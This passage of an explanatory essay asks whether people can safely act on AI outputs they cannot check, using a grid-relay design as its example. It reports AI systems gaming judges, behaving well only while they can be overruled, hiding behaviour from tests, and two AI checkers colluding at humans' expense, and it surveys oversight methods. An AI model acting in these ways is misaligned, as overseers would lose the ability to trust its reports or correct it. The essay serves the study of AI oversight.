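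But training does not directly reward a system for being right when nobody can check its answers. When Kenton and colleagues trained their solver without a critic, its track record, as measured by the judge's verdicts, steadily improved while its answers got worse. Tao told Live Science that AI systems "will cheat like crazy" to achieve a goal.

A system might also notice which of its answers people can check. Holden Karnofsky's *High-level hopes for AI alignment* compares this with the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean during the sport's crackdown on drugs because he was unusually good at hiding them. Finke and colleagues trained their test models to behave like this. The grid system may not do the same, but 3,000 successes could not rule it out.

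Karnofsky also describes a problem that can arise even if a system doesn't cheat during its tests. A system that behaves well while people can overrule it may behave differently once they can't, and it is hard to test this fairly in advance. He compares this to King Lear, who had to decide how much power to give each of his daughters but could observe them only while he was still king.

Engineers could test whether a system's success on checkable questions carries over to uncheckable ones. They could ask it questions that seem uncheckable but whose answers they have kept secret, such as the cause of an old blackout whose investigation was never published. If it did as well on these as on ordinary questions, they would have more reason to trust it on questions that nobody can answer. But a capable enough system might recognise the test, and they couldn't write such questions about ideas that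 no human has had.

### Yudkowsky's argument that powerful outputs cannot be checked

Yudkowsky thinks checking will fail in the cases that matter most. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a revised version of an essay he first published in 2022, he claims that there is "no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable". (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and AGI is artificial general intelligence.) By "pivotal" he means powerful enough to save the world, chiefly from other dangerous AI systems. His argument goes roughly like this:

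1. A pivotal output would achieve something that people can't already do. Otherwise they wouldn't need the AI system.
2. So it would rely on something that the system has worked out about the world and people haven't.
3. The output would have its effects in a world that people only partly understand. Because they don't know what the system knows, they couldn't foresee all of those effects by examining the output.
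4. The system might be trying to fool them, so they couldn't rely on its own account of the effects, or on its behaviour so far.
5. So people couldn't make sure that a pivotal output was safe before acting on it.

He illustrates the third step with an air conditioner. If someone showed the design to people in the thirteenth century, they would not understand why cold air came out, because it depends on laws of physics they had never heard of. They could still build one and check that it worked by feeling the air. But they would have no reason to worry about the gas in the pipes. Even twentieth-century engineers, who understood the design, used gases for more than forty years before chemists realised that those gases could destroy the ozone layer.

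The third step is true if it means that people could not foresee every effect of an output, but nobody can foresee every effect of anything. People need to know whether the output will do something terrible, which is a narrower question. Yudkowsky would reply that a system that wants to harm them will choose the effects they would miss. That is plausible, but it means that much of the argument depends on the fourth step. If the system were honest and told people about every danger it knew of, their ignorance would still leave them with a serious risk, but one more like the risk from refrigerants, whose side effects nobody chose in order to hurt people.

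The third step does not follow from the second alone. A system can know something that people don't and still produce an output they can check, as with the Riemann proof. Yudkowsky could reply that a theorem doesn't save the world. He may be right, but he would need a separate argument about which outputs could save it.

Yudkowsky thinks an overseer could no longer catch a dishonest AI system by having a second one examine its work once the two were advanced enough to understand each other's code. They could then make a deal at the humans' expense, for example by agreeing to share the benefits if the second system approved the first one's design. If he is right, agreement between the two would be even weaker evidence that the design is sound than agreement between copies of an honest system.

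### Whether evaluating is easier than generating

Christiano shares much of this pessimism. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his reply to Yudkowsky, he accepts that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. But he thinks evaluating an idea is typically easier than generating it. For example, researchers may spend years on a method that their colleagues can judge in a few weeks. If he is right, AI systems could propose ways to make later systems safer, and people could pick out the good proposals, including ones they could never have thought of.

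Wentworth denies that this works where it is needed. He accepts that evaluation is harder in some fields than in others, but thinks it is reliably easy only where people already have a precise mathematical account of what they are looking for. Physicists have such an account for many questions, and even they find evaluation hard where they don't. AI safety researchers mostly lack one.

Checking a completed sudoku is much easier than completing one, but some flaws are hard to notice. Some portable air conditioners push hot air out of the window through a single hose, which draws warm air into the house through gaps in the walls. The owner feels the cold air and may never realise how much of the benefit she is losing. Scientists can also misjudge each other's work for a long time, as when psychologists spent years building on some well-known findings before anyone discovered that they could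 not repeat them.

Even if Christiano is right that evaluation is easier than generation, it may still be too hard for the people doing it. Suppose checking a design takes a thousandth of the effort of inventing it. Someone who would need ten years to invent the design could check it in a few days, but someone who would need a million years to invent it would need a thousand years to check it. We mostly know how hard evaluation is from judging ideas we could understand, produced by people about as clever as ourselves who were usually not trying to deceive us. That experience supports Christiano's claim for systems a little better than we are, but becomes less useful as the gap grows.

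So the disagreement may be partly about whether AI systems can do valuable safety research before their ideas become too hard for people to judge. If they can, Christiano's view could be enough for a while, but it won't help much if the first really valuable ideas are also the first that nobody can judge.

### Waiting until people understand

Acting only on what people understand looks like the safest policy. The engineers would keep their old settings until somebody could explain the new ones, or ask the system for a simpler design. Bodkin and colleagues' proposed audits would impose a similar rule on AI research.

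In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues proposed a way to build a version of this policy into training. Normally, a system can earn reward for an early step because of what happens much later, so it may learn steps that work for reasons nobody can see. Their method instead rewards each step according to how promising an overseer thinks it is in advance, and ignores what it later leads to. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training encouraged it to write tests that were easy to pass. Under their method, it gained nothing from doing so, because later success could not make up for a bad test.

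If the electricity company used a system trained in this way, the system would be unlikely to propose an arrangement of relays whose benefits the engineers could not foresee. The engineers would be safer from hidden plans, but they would also lose good ideas that they couldn't recognise. Safety still wouldn't be guaranteed, because an overseer can approve a plan that she wrongly thinks she understands.

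The harm from waiting depends on how good the new design is. If it would prevent blackouts, keeping the old settings means more evenings when lifts stop and home ventilators run on batteries. A developer would also be worse off, because making solutions easier to follow can make them less accurate. Karnofsky guesses that AI systems without such limits will eventually be more powerful than systems with them, so a cautious company might lose business to a reckless one.

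This policy is also hard to apply consistently. The company probably has relay thresholds that somebody chose in the 1970s for reasons nobody now remembers. The engineers trust them because the lights have stayed on for fifty years. If they refused to rely on anything they didn't understand, they might have to give up some of the old settings as well.

### Going ahead without understanding

The engineers might instead try the new settings in small, reversible steps. They could begin with one district for a week in spring, compare the results with the simulator's, and restore the old settings if anything looked wrong. This limits the damage from an honest mistake, and each step adds to the record. The economist Filipe Campante argues that people may not need to understand something if they can tell that it works, but they will need a different kind of expert, one who knows how to test it.

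Small steps take time, and for a grid they may also be misleading. The settings might work only as a whole, so a trial in one district could fail even if the complete design is excellent. A trial during a mild spring week also can't show what happens on a hot evening with a line down. Some steps are also harder to reverse than they seem. The company can restore the old settings in a minute, but it can't undo the harm to someone whose ventilator battery ran out. After five years, it may have sold the old equipment and lost the staff who knew how to use it, even if no single step seemed hard to reverse.

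If the engineers accepted only formally verified outputs, they wouldn't have to trust the system's honesty about anything they had proved. But they might prove the wrong thing, as with the district that used only 1.5% of the city's electricity. The policy would also rule out most of what they might want from the system. They could demand a proof that no line will carry more than its rated load in a mathematical model of the grid, but not a proof that residents will be happy with the result. A good design might have to wait years for someone to formalise it.

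If the engineers trusted the record, they could load the settings today and benefit immediately. This is often sensible for routine decisions. A system that has predicted the next day's demand well for ten years will probably do so tomorrow, and if it is wrong, the company can buy extra power. Trusting the record is riskier in rare conditions. If the city has three hot evenings a year with a line down, ten years without a failure would show only that the failure rate on such evenings is below about 10%, and the company would be testing the design on residents throughout those years.

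These policies work better together. The engineers might trust the record for choosing when to charge the batteries, require a proof that no line will exceed its limit, and introduce the other settings one district at a time. They could also install a simple device they understand that restores the old settings whenever the voltage leaves a safe range or any district loses power for more than a minute. On a hot evening with a line down, the device would react to the district losing power even if nobody had predicted the outage. It might react too late for some people, and it could respond only to harms that somebody had thought to measure.
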